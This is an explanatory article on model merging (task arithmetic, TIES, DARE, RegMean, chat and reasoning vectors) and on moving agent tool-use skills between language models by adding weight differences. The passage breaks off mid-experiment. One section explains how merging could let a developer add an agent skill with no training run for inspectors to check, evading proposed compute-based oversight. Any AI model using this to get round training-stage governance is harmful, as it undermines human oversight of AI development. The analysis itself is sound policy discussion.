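# Transferring agent skills between language models by merging weights

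## What does it mean to transfer a skill by adding weights?

Model merging combines two or more trained neural networks into a new one of the same size by doing arithmetic on their internal numbers, called parameters. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026), a survey of the field, defines it as combining the parameters of several networks into one "without additional training". For some years researchers mostly merged models that labelled pictures or answered a question in one go. More recently they have tried merging agents, which use tools and work through a task in many steps.

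### Weights, training and agents

A language model takes in a stretch of text and computes a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. It does this with a long chain of multiplications and additions, and the fixed numbers in that chain are its weights. Many of the models in the merging experiments have seven or eight billion weights. A training program starts them at random values, compares the model's predictions with real text, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. The gradient gives that direction. The first and longest stage of training, on a huge and mixed body of text, produces the base model.

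Developers then train the base model further, which is called fine-tuning. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they collect example outputs and train the model to reproduce them. To make an agent, they use recorded sessions in which a person or, often, a stronger model completed a task such as booking a flight or fixing a bug.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts a task and a program scores each attempt, for instance by checking whether repaired code passes its tests. Training then makes the moves in high-scoring attempts more likely. This takes a lot of computation because the model has to play every attempt through. *Knowledge is Not Enough* (Tang, Wang and Zhang, 2026) gives an example of what RL can add. A model trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) had to download a post from a private Instagram account. It recalled the right function, got an error back, and started calling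 tools that do not exist. A second model with the same knowledge, plus a weight change taken from an RL run, handled the error. This is a single hand-picked case, but it shows the kind of skill that adding weights is meant to transfer.

An agent is a language model running in a loop. The model writes some reasoning and then a request in an agreed format, such as a search query or a command. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. This repeats until the model gives a final answer. Anyone can download the software, but the harder part, which merging is meant to transfer, is in the model's weights. They determine when the model stops reasoning and acts, whether it writes requests that the software will accept, and what it does after a failure.

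### The task vector

Take a base model and a copy of it that someone has fine-tuned. Both have the same number of weights in the same places, so it is possible to subtract one model from the other, number by number. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, called the resulting list of differences a task vector. If θ₀ is the full list of base weights and θ₁ the list after fine-tuning, the task vector is

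τ = θ₁ − θ₀

and applying it to some model with weights θ gives

θ_new = θ + λτ

where λ, the merge coefficient, is an ordinary number that sets how strongly to apply the change.

Suppose a base model has only four weights, which is enough to show all the operations. One developer fine-tunes it for tool use, and another fine-tunes the same base model for medical questions.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
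|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Tool-use model | 0.70 | −0.20 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| Tool-use task vector | +0.20 | 0 | −0.10 | +0.10 |
| Base plus half the vector (λ = 0.5) | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| Base minus the vector (λ = −1) | 0.30 | −0.20 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Medical model | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Medical model plus tool-use vector (λ = 1) | 0.70 | −0.50 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

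Adding the whole tool-use vector to the base model just gives back the tool-use model. Adding half of it gives a model midway between the two. Subtracting it moves the base model away from tool use.

The last row shows a model that nobody trained, made by adding the tool-use model's changes to the medical model. The tool-use model is the donor and the medical model is the target. Weights 1 and 4 take on the tool-use change, and weight 2 keeps the medical one. Medical training raised weight 3 by 0.10 and tool-use training lowered it by 0.10, so the sum returns it to its base value and both skills lose something. This kind of conflict is called interference. It is common throughout a model with eight billion weights, and much of the work on merging methods is about how to resolve it.

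Experiments have found that adding weights often works, but the arithmetic doesn't guarantee that the model in the last row will be any good at medicine or at using tools. The effect of adding 0.20 to one weight depends on all the others, so the sum could have been a model that produces gibberish.

### The experiments of 2022

Ilharco and colleagues used CLIP, which matches pictures to descriptions, and the language models GPT-2 and T5, all of which are small and old by today's standards.

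Their best-known result comes from subtraction. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on highly toxic internet comments, which raised the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 57%. Subtracting the resulting task vector from the original model reduced the share to 0.8% and made the model only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text (its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 16.4 to 16.9). Subtracting a random vector of the same size left toxicity unchanged, so the reduction depended on the direction of the change. Fine-tuning on polite comments, the more obvious remedy, only reduced the share to 1.8%.

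To test addition, they fine-tuned CLIP separately on eight image tasks, including satellite photographs, traffic signs and handwritten digits, and compared each merged model with the specialists it came from. Models built from two task vectors kept 98.9% of the specialists' accuracy on average, and the model built from all eight kept 91.2%. The language results were weaker. The team searched 427 public T5 checkpoints for task vectors that might help with four text-classification tasks, and the best choices raised the average score from 78.1 to 78.6.

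They also combined task vectors by analogy. To classify Yelp reviews as positive or negative without labelled Yelp reviews, they took the task vector of a classifier trained on Amazon reviews, added a vector from plain training on Yelp text, and subtracted one from plain training on Amazon text. With the mid-sized T5, the resulting classifier was 93.0% accurate on Yelp reviews, compared with 92.3% for the Amazon classifier and 93.4% for a model trained on real Yelp labels.

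Ilharco and colleagues speculated that task vectors can be added without much interference because vectors for different tasks are mostly close to right angles. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles (it is about −0.13 in the invented example above), and found that it was mostly close to 0 for different tasks. McClendon (2026), in *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar pattern in a very different setting, with cosines of 0.06 to 0.10 between the task vectors of two agents that had learned easier and harder tasks by RL. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) analyses mathematically when adding and subtracting task vectors works in transformers, the kind of network behind language models.

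The 2022 paper states two limits. The models must have the same architecture for the subtraction to make sense, and in every experiment they had also started from the same pretrained weights. Merging agents carries a further risk, because an agent's mistake can affect the steps that follow, while an image classifier's mistake affects only one picture. *ARM* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a small deviation in the format of a tool call can lead to a string of failures. Good results on single-step tasks are therefore a reason to try merging agents, but only weak evidence that it will work.

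### Three operations that share a name

Work on merging agents covers three different operations, and evidence for one of them can be poor evidence for another.

*Adding an agent's task vector to a model that is not an agent.* In *Securing the Floor and Raising the Ceiling*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) started with a model that answers questions about pictures and had no dedicated training in searching for information. The donor was Search-R1, a text-only model that had learned by RL to use a search engine. Both descend from the same base model, Qwen2.5-7B. The team combined the two task vectors and left the target's picture-processing parts unchanged. The merged model, which had no training on searching with pictures, searched by text on 78.94% of the questions in the MMSearch benchmark. Its accuracy was roughly five percentage points higher than that of the original model answering directly.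 Instructing the original model to act as a search agent had raised accuracy by less than two points.

*Adding another skill to an agent.* Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *M2A*, instead started with a coding agent and added a reasoning vector from a model good at long mathematical reasoning. The merged agent resolved 51.2% of the software problems in SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real issues from GitHub, up from 44.0% before the merge. Adding too much of the reasoning vector can damage the agent's existing skill, because the agent then thinks at length and acts too little.

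*Merging several agents into one.* Feng and colleagues merged three agents built on Qwen3-8B. One had learned customer-service tools, one office software, and one a mixture of operating-system and web-shopping tasks. Across six benchmarks, the three agents averaged between 30.9 and 36.4, and the merged model averaged 44.6. However, the merged model scored only 28.5 on the customer-service agent's own benchmark, where that agent scored 43.8. *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026) similarly merges agents trained with RL, one for coding, one for tool use and one for tasks with very long texts.

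The first two operations produce the same model if both coefficients are 1. A coding agent is the base model plus an agent vector, so adding a reasoning vector gives base plus agent plus reasoning. Adding the agent vector to the reasoning model gives the same sum. The operations differ in which model the developer already had, which skill is protected where the changes conflict, and what the experiment measures. The coding experiment shows that tool use can survive a merge. Only the search experiment shows tool use appearing in a model that made little use of tools before, so it is the more relevant test of whether adding weights can turn a non-agent into an agent.

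Even there, a model that is "not an agent" may have some agent skill. Before the specialised training, Qwen3-8B scored 32.0 on the customer-service benchmark in Feng and colleagues' tests, while the office and operating-system agents fine-tuned from it scored about 16. Recent open models can already use tools to some extent, so a merge should be credited only with what it adds.

### What "no new training run" leaves out

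Papers on merging often call the method "training-free". The term describes the merging step, which uses no gradient updates, and not how the donor model was produced.

Tang and colleagues fine-tune a model by SFT on documents from one domain, continue with RL in that domain, and subtract the SFT weights from the RL weights to isolate what the RL contributed. This difference is similar to a task vector, except that a task vector is computed by subtracting the base model's weights. They then give a separate copy of the model light SFT on documents from a new domain and, instead of running RL there, add the RL difference with a coefficient of 1. On ToolBench, a test of calling software functions, success rose by 10.3 percentage points on average, with gains in tool categories that were not part of the RL training.

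Often somebody else has already trained the donor. Search-R1 and the three agents that Feng and colleagues merged were all public downloads. Wang, Zhou and colleagues downloaded their reasoning model but trained the coding agent themselves, on 30,000 examples. Some merging methods also need calibration data, a small set of examples run through the models to find which weights matter. Feng and colleagues used 1,240 recorded sessions for this. Running the examples takes computing time but does not train the models.

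The merge takes one subtraction, one multiplication and one addition for each of eight billion weights. That is about 24 billion operations, which a laptop can do in minutes.

This matters for proposals that would leave developers free to build AI tools but restrict autonomous agents, and that would check compliance at the training stage. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit, wants developers to register the training of any model that is strong in both generality and intelligence. If the model is also strongly autonomous, meaning that it can do many-step tasks without significant human oversight, the developer would need approval of a safety plan before training. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, instead propose banning training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitoring those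 above 10²². Merging two eight-billion-weight models takes about 400 billion times less computation than the lower threshold. A developer could train a permitted tool under full inspection, then add the task vector of an agent that someone else had trained, with no further training run for an inspector to check. The Future of Life Institute's separate rules for deployment would still apply to the merged model.

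## How do merging methods combine weights, and why does the result work?

Adding one task vector to a model requires only a single scaling coefficient. When two or more are added, they change some of the same weights in different ways, and merging methods differ mainly in how they handle those weights.

### Averaging, SLERP and task arithmetic

Uniform averaging takes the mean of each weight across n models:

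θ_avg = (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θₙ) / n

If all the models come from one base model θ₀, averaging their weights gives θ₀ + (τ₁ + … + τₙ)/n, where τᵢ = θᵢ − θ₀ is the change model i learned. Each model therefore contributes one nth of the change it learned. A weighted average of two models is (1 − x)θ₁ + xθ₂, which moves in a straight line from the first model to the second as x goes from 0 to 1.

SLERP, short for spherical linear interpolation, follows an arc instead. Agarwal, Bonagiri and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Model Merging*, give the standard formula, which in the same notation is

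θ(x) = [sin((1 − x)Ω) / sin Ω] θ₁ + [sin(xΩ) / sin Ω] θ₂

where Ω is the angle between the two full lists of weights. The arc preserves length: the midpoint of a straight line between two equally long vectors at right angles is 29% shorter than either, and the midpoint of the arc is not. But two models fine-tuned from one base point in almost the same direction, so Ω is tiny and SLERP gives nearly the same weights as averaging. It also joins only two models at a time. To merge a third, a developer has to add it afterwards, and the order affects the result.

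Task arithmetic with several vectors adds them all and scales the sum:

θ = θ₀ + λ(τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τₙ)

Setting λ = 1/n gives uniform averaging, and setting λ = 1 adds every change at full strength. Ilharco and colleagues recommended λ = 0.4 as a default, which for eight models applies each change more than three times as strongly as averaging does.

### TIES and DARE

Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, identified two ways in which these sums lose information. Small, unimportant changes in some models dilute a change that matters to another, and changes with opposite signs cancel. Their method has three steps:

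1. Trim. In each task vector, keep the entries with the largest magnitudes (by default the top 20%) and set the rest to zero.
2. Elect a sign. For each weight, add up the trimmed entries. The sign of the total wins, so one large change can outvote several small ones.
3. Average those that agree. For each weight, take the mean of the non-zero entries that have the winning sign, and ignore the others.

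The result is one merged task vector, which the developer multiplies by λ and adds to the base model. Across eleven tasks, Yadav and colleagues found that models trimmed to the top 20% of their changes did about as well as untrimmed ones. Sign conflicts occurred even between two trimmed models and became more frequent as the team added more models.

*Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced DARE (drop and rescale), which sets each entry of a task vector to zero with probability p and multiplies the remaining entries by 1/(1 − p). The rescaling offsets the dropped entries on average, so the expected value of an entry Δw is still Δw, and the expected output of a linear layer stays the same. This argument covers the average over many random draws in a single layer. A developer uses one draw in a network with many layers and non-linear steps between them, so whether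 DARE works has to be tested experimentally.

In experiments, Yu and colleagues could usually drop 90% of a fine-tuned model's changes with little loss. They could drop even 99% from a 70-billion-weight mathematics model, but not from its 7- and 13-billion-weight versions. Rescaling the remaining changes was essential. With 90% of the changes dropped, the 7-billion-weight model's internal outputs kept a cosine similarity to the originals above 0.95 with rescaling, and about 0.68 without it.

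The table shows an invented example with a tool-use vector and a medical vector, each with five entries. Their signs conflict only at weight 2. TIES keeps the largest three entries of each vector and uses λ = 1. DARE uses p = 0.5, so it doubles the entries that survive, and the table shows one possible random draw followed by averaging.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 | Weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
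| Tool-use vector | +0.40 | +0.30 | +0.02 | −0.20 | −0.04 |
| Medical vector | +0.20 | −0.50 | +0.30 | −0.04 | −0.02 |
| **Averaging** | +0.30 | −0.10 | +0.16 | −0.12 | −0.03 |
| Tool-use vector, trimmed | +0.40 | +0.30 | 0 | −0.20 | 0 |
| Medical vector, trimmed | +0.20 | −0.50 | +0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Elected sign | + | − | + | − | none |
| **TIES** | +0.30 | −0.50 | +0.30 | −0.20 | 0 |
| Tool-use vector after DARE | +0.80 | 0 | 0 | −0.40 | −0.08 |
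| Medical vector after DARE | 0 | −1.00 | +0.60 | 0 | −0.04 |
| **DARE, then averaging** | +0.40 | −0.50 | +0.30 | −0.20 | −0.06 |

Averaging gives −0.10 at weight 2, which is a fifth the size of the medical change and has the opposite sign to the tool-use change. It also roughly halves the changes at weights 3 and 4, which matter to only one of the models. TIES keeps those two changes at full size. At weight 2, it keeps the medical change because 0.50 is larger than 0.30, and discards the tool-use change. If that change helped the model write valid tool calls, the merged model loses that help.

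DARE also gives −0.50 at weight 2, but only because this draw dropped the tool-use entry. The four equally likely outcomes there are 0, +0.30, −0.50 and −0.20, and their mean is −0.10, the same value that averaging gives. DARE therefore avoids collisions by chance and has no rule for choosing between conflicting entries. With p = 0.9, both vectors keep their entry at only one weight in a hundred, so collisions become rare.

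In practice, merging can preserve a skill or damage it. Yu and colleagues merged an instruction-following model with a mathematics model, each with 13 billion weights. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the instruction model scored 2.2% and the mathematics model 64.2%. The merged model scored 66.3% with plain task arithmetic, and adding DARE made no difference. With TIES it scored 15.8%, which DARE raised to 36.2%.

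DARE also requires the weight changes to be small, within about 0.002 in these experiments, which can rule out heavily trained models. WizardCoder is a fine-tuned version of Code Llama, which is Llama 2 after long further training on code. Most of WizardCoder's changes from Llama 2 were far larger than 0.002, and dropping just 10% of these changes cut its score on a programming test from 63.4% to zero.

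### RegMean and RegMean++

The methods above look only at the weights. RegMean also uses calibration data, to find out which inputs each layer actually receives. Most layers multiply a table of inputs X by a matrix of weights W. For each such layer, RegMean picks the merged matrix whose outputs come closest, in total squared error, to the outputs of the original layers on their own inputs. This is ordinary linear regression, so there is an exact solution:

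W = (Σ XᵢᵀXᵢ)⁻¹ Σ XᵢᵀXᵢWᵢ

Suppose a linear layer has a single weight, which is 2 in model A and 4 in model B, and the squared inputs sum to 9 for A and 1 for B. Averaging gives 3. RegMean gives (9 × 2 + 1 × 4)/10 = 2.2, which is closer to A's weight because A's squared inputs have the larger sum. In practice, RegMean also shrinks the off-diagonal entries of each XᵀX matrix and averages the parameters outside linear layers.

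*RegMean++* (Nguyen, Dang and colleagues, 2025) corrects a mismatch in this procedure. RegMean collects the inputs to, say, layer 10 by running each original model. But in the merged model, layer 10 receives the output of the merged layer 9, which differs somewhat, and the differences build up with depth. RegMean++ merges from the bottom layer up and feeds each layer the outputs of the layers already merged.

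On eight image-classification tasks with a small CLIP model, Nguyen and colleagues measured average accuracies of 66.3% for uniform averaging, 67.5% for task arithmetic, 71.9% for TIES, 82.4% for RegMean and 84.4% for RegMean++. The separate specialist models averaged 90.3%. Such rankings are not very stable, though. With the same type of CLIP model, Yadav and colleagues had found TIES ahead of RegMean, at 73.6% to 71.8%.

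### Why a merged model is not noise

Training reduces the loss, a number that measures how wrong a model's outputs are. Almost any arbitrary setting of eight billion weights has a high loss and produces gibberish, so we need to explain why a merged model, whose weights are computed by arithmetic, usually doesn't.

The usual explanation is linear mode connectivity. Take two trained models, move along the straight line between them and measure the loss at each point. The loss barrier is the highest loss on the way minus the loss of the worse of the two models:

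barrier = max over x of L(θ(x)) − max(L(θ₁), L(θ₂))

If the barrier is close to zero, the models are linearly mode-connected, and every weighted average of them works about as well as the worse model, or better.

Researchers have observed that models fine-tuned from one base tend to be connected in this way. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) reports a direct test on two language models, one trained with GRPO, a common form of RL, and the other with evolution strategies, which try out random changes to the weights. Blends at three points along the line between the two showed no significant barrier and often matched or beat both models. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) relies on the same property to justify blending a model that answers directly with one that reasons at length.

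A shared base matters partly because the units inside a layer have no natural order. Shuffling them and rearranging the connecting weights to match produces a network that behaves identically. Two networks trained from different random starts will therefore have similar units in different places, and averaging their weights mixes unrelated units. Fine-tuning leaves the base model's units where they were. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) notes that models without this shared history generally need realignment before linear interpolation between their weights works.

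There is some theory too. Song and Zheng cite a standard bound on the loss of a midpoint:

L(θ_avg) − ½(L(θ₁) + L(θ₂)) ≤ (K/8) ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

K limits how sharply the loss can curve, and ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ is the distance between the models. Fine-tuning moves a model only a short way from its base, so two models fine-tuned from the same base are close together and the right-hand side is small. But K is a worst-case value for the whole surface, and nobody has a useful estimate of it for a large language model. The bound is therefore a reason to expect closeness to help, but not a way to predict whether a particular merge will succeed. Song and Zheng also describe a proof that sufficiently wide two-layer networks are linearly mode-connected with high probability. That proof doesn't cover models like Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, each with several parts.

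Even where connectivity holds, it does not guarantee that a merged model keeps both parents' skills. In the mathematics merge above, one parent scored 2.2%, so a blend could meet the definition for mathematics by doing no worse than that parent. Connectivity makes a collapse into gibberish unlikely, but the blend may still lose the skill. Some merges also fall outside the straight line between the parents. The line's midpoint is the base plus half of each task vector. Task arithmetic with λ = 1 goes twice as far from the base in the same direction, and the absence of a barrier between the parents does not guarantee good performance there.

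The other common explanation, suggested by Ilharco and colleagues, is that task vectors are nearly orthogonal (at right angles), so adding one barely changes the model's position along the other. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) compared the task vectors of twelve public fine-tuned models for each of four language models. Most cosines were close to zero. No pair of Qwen3-4B variants exceeded 0.02, but three pairs of Llama-3.1-8B variants were above 0.25, the highest at 0.52.

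Low cosines between task vectors don't show that skills occupy separate parts of the network, because two random lists of eight billion numbers are almost always nearly orthogonal too, with a typical cosine of about 0.00001. Xia (2026), in *Joint Null-Space Projection for Data-Free Model Merging*, compared the input directions that each task's changes respond to most strongly. Between image tasks, these directions overlapped by 0.179 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, where chance would give about 0.02. Overlap isn't necessarily harmful, since two tasks may benefit from the same change. Xia's null-space method, which removes the overlapping parts, did much better than task arithmetic on images but worse on a language model whose task vectors overlapped almost as much.

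### Choosing the coefficients

Every method has settings that the developer must choose, such as λ, p in DARE, and the share of entries that TIES keeps. These choices can matter as much as the method. In Yadav and colleagues' tests with the small CLIP model, task arithmetic reached 60.4% with the default λ = 0.4 and 70.1% with a tuned value. *Realistic Evaluation of Model Merging for Compositional Generalization* (2024) found that some methods are much more sensitive to these settings than others.

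*From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) describes the standard procedure, which is to try a range of values, keep the one that does best on a validation set, and report its score on separate test data. Each candidate is a complete model that has to be built and tested, and testing an agent means running it through many-step tasks. The number of options grows quickly when merging several models. If four models are merged one after another, with three methods available at each step, there are 24 orders and 27 sequences of methods, or 648 possible plans.

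*SimMerge* (Bolton, Aakanksha and colleagues, 2026) trained a small predictor to choose the merging method and order from measurements that take little compute, such as how far two models' outputs differ on a few unlabelled examples. Across the 240 pairs in its training data, averaging was the best of three methods in 96 cases, SLERP in 88 and TIES in 56. Some of the split between averaging and SLERP may be chance, since they give such similar weights, but no method was best often enough to be a safe default.

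Choosing the coefficient on the test benchmark makes results look better than they are. Suppose a developer tries twenty values of λ on a benchmark of 100 agent tasks, and every merged model has a true success rate of 40%. The measured scores would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about five points. If they varied independently, the best of the twenty would average around 49%, nine points above the true rate. With 500 tasks the gap would be about four points. The real inflation is smaller because merges with neighbouring coefficients tend to pass and fail the same tasks, but it always favours the merged model, and the unmerged model in the comparison usually gets only one attempt.

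Agarwal and colleagues used a sound method to tune merges of instruction, mathematics and coding models. They tuned on 30% of each benchmark and re-tested the best on the other 70%. Xia, by contrast, acknowledges choosing the method's one setting on the same eight image tasks used to report results. Xia also used the best coefficient on those tasks for most rival methods, which makes the comparison fairer but all the scores somewhat optimistic.

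### Simple methods against elaborate ones

Hitit and colleagues published the broadest recent comparison on language models in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in March 2026. They used two Llama 3 models and two Qwen3 models with 3 to 8 billion weights. For each model, they downloaded twelve public fine-tuned versions, regardless of whether their purposes were compatible. These included finance and medical models, models for particular languages, and models with their refusals removed. The team merged random subsets of two to twelve versions and tested the results on sixteen benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning.

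Besides task arithmetic and TIES, they tested four newer methods. Model Stock moves from the base towards the average of the models, and moves less when the models disagree more. TSV-Merge, Iso-C and Subspace Boosting break each layer's change into separate directions. TSV-Merge keeps each model's strongest directions and makes them orthogonal, Iso-C gives all directions equal strength, and Subspace Boosting strengthens the weak ones. The table gives the average change in accuracy from the starting model, in percentage points.

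| Method | 2 models merged | 4 models | 12 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic (normalised) | −0.02 | +0.50 | +1.02 |
| TIES | +0.11 | +0.14 | +0.13 |
| Model Stock | +0.02 | +0.06 | +0.13 |
| Task arithmetic with Subspace Boosting | −4.52 | −2.55 | +1.07 |
| TSV-Merge | −1.41 | −1.75 | −2.36 |
| Iso-C | −0.47 | −1.23 | −5.36 |

Task arithmetic was the only method to give steady gains. Its merges of six or more models all beat the starting model, even though only a quarter of the individual fine-tuned models did. For three of the four starting models, the merge of all twelve fine-tuned versions also beat the best single one. The gains were small, however, and merging only two models gave no gain on average.

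The study's "task arithmetic" is actually uniform averaging, because the software divided the sum of the task vectors by their number and the team set λ to 1. When they turned this division off, accuracy fell quickly as λ rose. The average of twelve orthogonal vectors of equal length is 29% as long as each of them, so these merged models stayed close to the starting weights. TSV-Merge and Iso-C moved the weights much further and did worst. The study is therefore good evidence for caution about moving weights far, but little evidence about adding whole task vectors.

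The team chose λ on the same benchmarks they reported, but this probably didn't decide the ranking. The accuracy of the averaged models hardly changed as λ varied from 0.1 to 1.9, so there was little to gain from tuning it. TIES did best at 0.1, the lowest value they tried, and still trailed.

The ranking doesn't carry over to every kind of merge. On the image tasks of Nguyen and colleagues, TSV-Merge and Iso-C beat task arithmetic by about fifteen points. Agarwal and colleagues merged two or three language models with clearly different skills and tuned each method with about a hundred trials. TIES gave the best trade-offs between skills in three of four cases, but it did very badly in the three-model Llama merge when its settings were chosen at random. Hitit and colleagues themselves found that three mathematics and three medical models based on Qwen3-8B merged with almost no loss, whichever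 method they used.

Merging an agent with a specialist is more like these cases, which involve a few models with distinct skills, than like merging twelve arbitrary downloaded models. But nearly all the language benchmarks in these comparisons test a single answer. A method can raise average accuracy by a point by staying near the base model, while an agent merge has to keep enough of the task vector for the model to call tools correctly over many steps. Methods made for agents, such as ARM (for merging several agents) and RAM (for agents trained with RL), therefore try to identify the weight changes that the behaviour depends on before averaging.

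## Can tool use be added to a model by adding a weight difference?

Adding a weight difference can give a model tool use that it lacked, at least when the difference includes everything the donor model learned after its base stage. It is less clear that a developer can transfer something narrower, such as what a model learned in one RL run on tools, because the target models in the main experiment already had some training in writing tool calls. The method comes from earlier work on chat and mathematical reasoning, where it was also hard to separate what the difference added from what the target model could already do.

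### Chat vectors

In 2023, most open chat models worked best in English, and few teams had the data to train one in another language. Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Chat Vector*, found a shortcut. Meta had released Llama 2 both as a base model and as a chat model, so they subtracted one from the other and added the difference to a model that had learned Chinese:

τ = θ_chat − θ_base

θ_new = θ_CP + τ

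θ_CP is the base model after continued pretraining, which means further training on plain text. The text was 3.1 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of Traditional Chinese. This model had no training in conversation, so its ability to chat had to come from the chat vector τ.

GPT-4 scored the answers to 80 questions on a scale from 0 to 10. The Chinese model, which has 13 billion weights, scored 7.03 with the chat vector. It scored 6.13 after SFT on about 80,000 Chinese prompts and answers, and 7.37 with both. Llama 2's chat version, further trained on Chinese, scored only 6.46. Further training seems to weaken an existing chat skill, so it is better to add the skill afterwards.

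The vector also transferred the chat model's tendency to avoid unsafe answers. On test prompts about insults, the model with SFT alone gave unsafe answers 66.0% of the time, compared with 13.5% for the model with the vector alone.

One example, from a single conversation, is closer to what agents do because it requires a skill that spans several turns. The Chinese SFT data contained only single exchanges, so it did not teach this skill. The model with SFT and the chat vector could still recall a phrase that the user had earlier asked it to remember, while the model that started from Llama 2's chat version could not.

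As a side effect, the merged models often answered in English. The table shows this for a second model, the publicly available Chinese-LLaMA, which also has 13 billion weights.

| Target | Coefficient | GPT-4 mark | Answers in Chinese | Unsafe answers about insults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining only | 1 | 7.07 | 65.0% | 2.5% |
| Continued pretraining only | 0.5 | 4.61 | 100% | 47.5% |
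| With its own SFT | 0 | 7.58 | 100% | 5.0% |
| With its own SFT | 0.5 | 7.89 | 100% | 1.5% |
| With its own SFT | 1 | 7.86 | 66.3% | 2.0% |

Halving the vector made the model answer in Chinese again. This did no harm when the target had its own SFT, but without SFT the model became much worse at following instructions and much less safe. A scaled-down vector can therefore look sufficient when the target's own training supplies most of the skill. The scores are only a rough guide, since GPT-4 gave 7.07 to a model that answered a third of the Chinese questions in English, and no human graders checked the scores.

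Others soon used the same subtraction. *Balancing Continuous Pre-Training and Instruction Fine-Tuning* (2024) calls the difference an "instruction residual" and notes that it is available only if both the base and instruction-tuned models have been published. Later work, which *GIFT* (2026) reviews, also moved such differences from one version of a model to the next.

### Reasoning vectors

A chat vector contains everything that happened between the base model and the chat model. Zbeeb, Hammoud and Ghanem (2025), in *Reasoning Vectors*, tried to isolate the part that RL contributes. They took two public versions of Qwen2.5, one trained by SFT on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K and the other trained on the same problems with GRPO, and subtracted:

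v = θ_GRPO − θ_SFT

Adding v at full strength to Qwen2.5-Instruct, the official instruction-tuned version, raised accuracy on GSM8K from 45.1% to 47.7% for the model with 1.5 billion weights and from 55.3% to 58.9% for the one with 7 billion. Scores on HumanEval, a programming test, rose by 2.2 points for the smaller model and 2.5 for the larger, but the larger model lost 1.5 points on science questions.

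The paper's headline gains are larger, about five points on GSM8K, because they include the effect of adding "Think step by step" to the prompt. The unmodified models didn't get that prompt in the comparison, so some of the extra gain may not come from the vector. Each result also comes from a single run. The unmodified small model scores 45.1% in one table and 45.7% in another, which gives an idea of the noise.

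The biggest gain was on BigBenchHard, a set of logic and tracking puzzles, where the vector alone raised the small model's score from 6.7% to 16.9%. The 7-billion-parameter model gained less than one point there. A score of 6.7% is so low that the small model may often have failed to give its answer in a form the scoring program could read, and the vector may have improved its formatting more than its reasoning.

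Subtracting the vector cut the small model's GSM8K score to 33.4%. Zbeeb and colleagues take this as evidence that the vector contains reasoning ability, but they report no control to rule out general damage to the model. Ilharco and colleagues had included one in their toxicity experiment by also subtracting a random vector of the same size.

It is also uncertain what the subtraction isolates. If the RL run started from the SFT model, v is exactly what RL changed. If both runs started separately from a base model θ₀, then

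v = (θ_GRPO − θ₀) − (θ_SFT − θ₀) = τ_GRPO − τ_SFT

and adding v also removes the SFT change from the target. Tang and colleagues read the study in this second way, and made sure in their own work that RL continued from the SFT model.

In *Enhancing Japanese Large Language Models with Reasoning Vectors*, Oguchi, Wei and colleagues (2025) transferred reasoning across languages. They subtracted the weights of Qwen-32B from those of s1-32B, which had learned to reason by SFT on just 1,000 worked solutions. They then added the difference, multiplied by a coefficient, to EZO, a Japanese version of Qwen2.5 with 32 billion weights. On the 30 problems of a 2024 American mathematics competition, EZO went from 4 correct answers to 10 in Japanese and from 7 to 16 in English, slightly better than s1-32B, which had 9 and 14. EZO's score never fell as the coefficient rose from 0.25 to 1.

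However, Oguchi and colleagues graded very loosely, counting a response as correct if it contained the right answer anywhere. Answers in this competition are whole numbers below 1,000, so the long solutions that reasoning models write are more likely to contain the right number by accident. With 30 problems and one run, the study is little more than a promising sign.

Neither study involved tools, and better reasoning does not automatically bring tool use. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ACLArena*, trained a base model in stages and tested it after each. RL on mathematics alone raised its score on a test of searching for facts from 13.3 to 22.0. On a simulated shop's customer-service tasks, which can involve up to fifteen tools, the score slipped from 3.5 to 2.3. Training on those tools later took it to 34.0. If training on mathematics doesn't teach a model to handle a shop's tools,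 there is little reason to expect the resulting weight change to do so. (Adding a reasoning vector to a coding agent is a different case, because the agent can already use its tools.)

### A skill vector from one category of tools

Tang and colleagues, who call their method Parametric Skill Transfer (PaST), tested a vector learned on tools. They used ToolBench, a collection of more than 16,000 functions that online services offer to other software, in categories such as weather, email and movies. They made the test harder by giving the model only the functions' names, so it had to remember what each one did and which inputs it needed.

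The team started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and took Movies, with 111 functions, as the source category:

1. They trained the model by SFT on the documentation of the Movies functions, on plain-language descriptions of them, and on questions linking each name to its use. A second round of SFT used the opening steps of recorded ToolBench sessions, to teach the format: a thought, then the name of a function, then its inputs.
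2. They continued with 180 steps of RL on Movies tasks, allowing up to five turns per task. GPT-4o-mini played the part of the tools. It read the documentation, checked the model's inputs, and made up a plausible reply or an error message.
3. They subtracted the SFT model from the RL model to get the skill vector.
4. They gave copies of the original model the same kind of SFT for 20 other categories, and added the Movies vector with a coefficient of 1.

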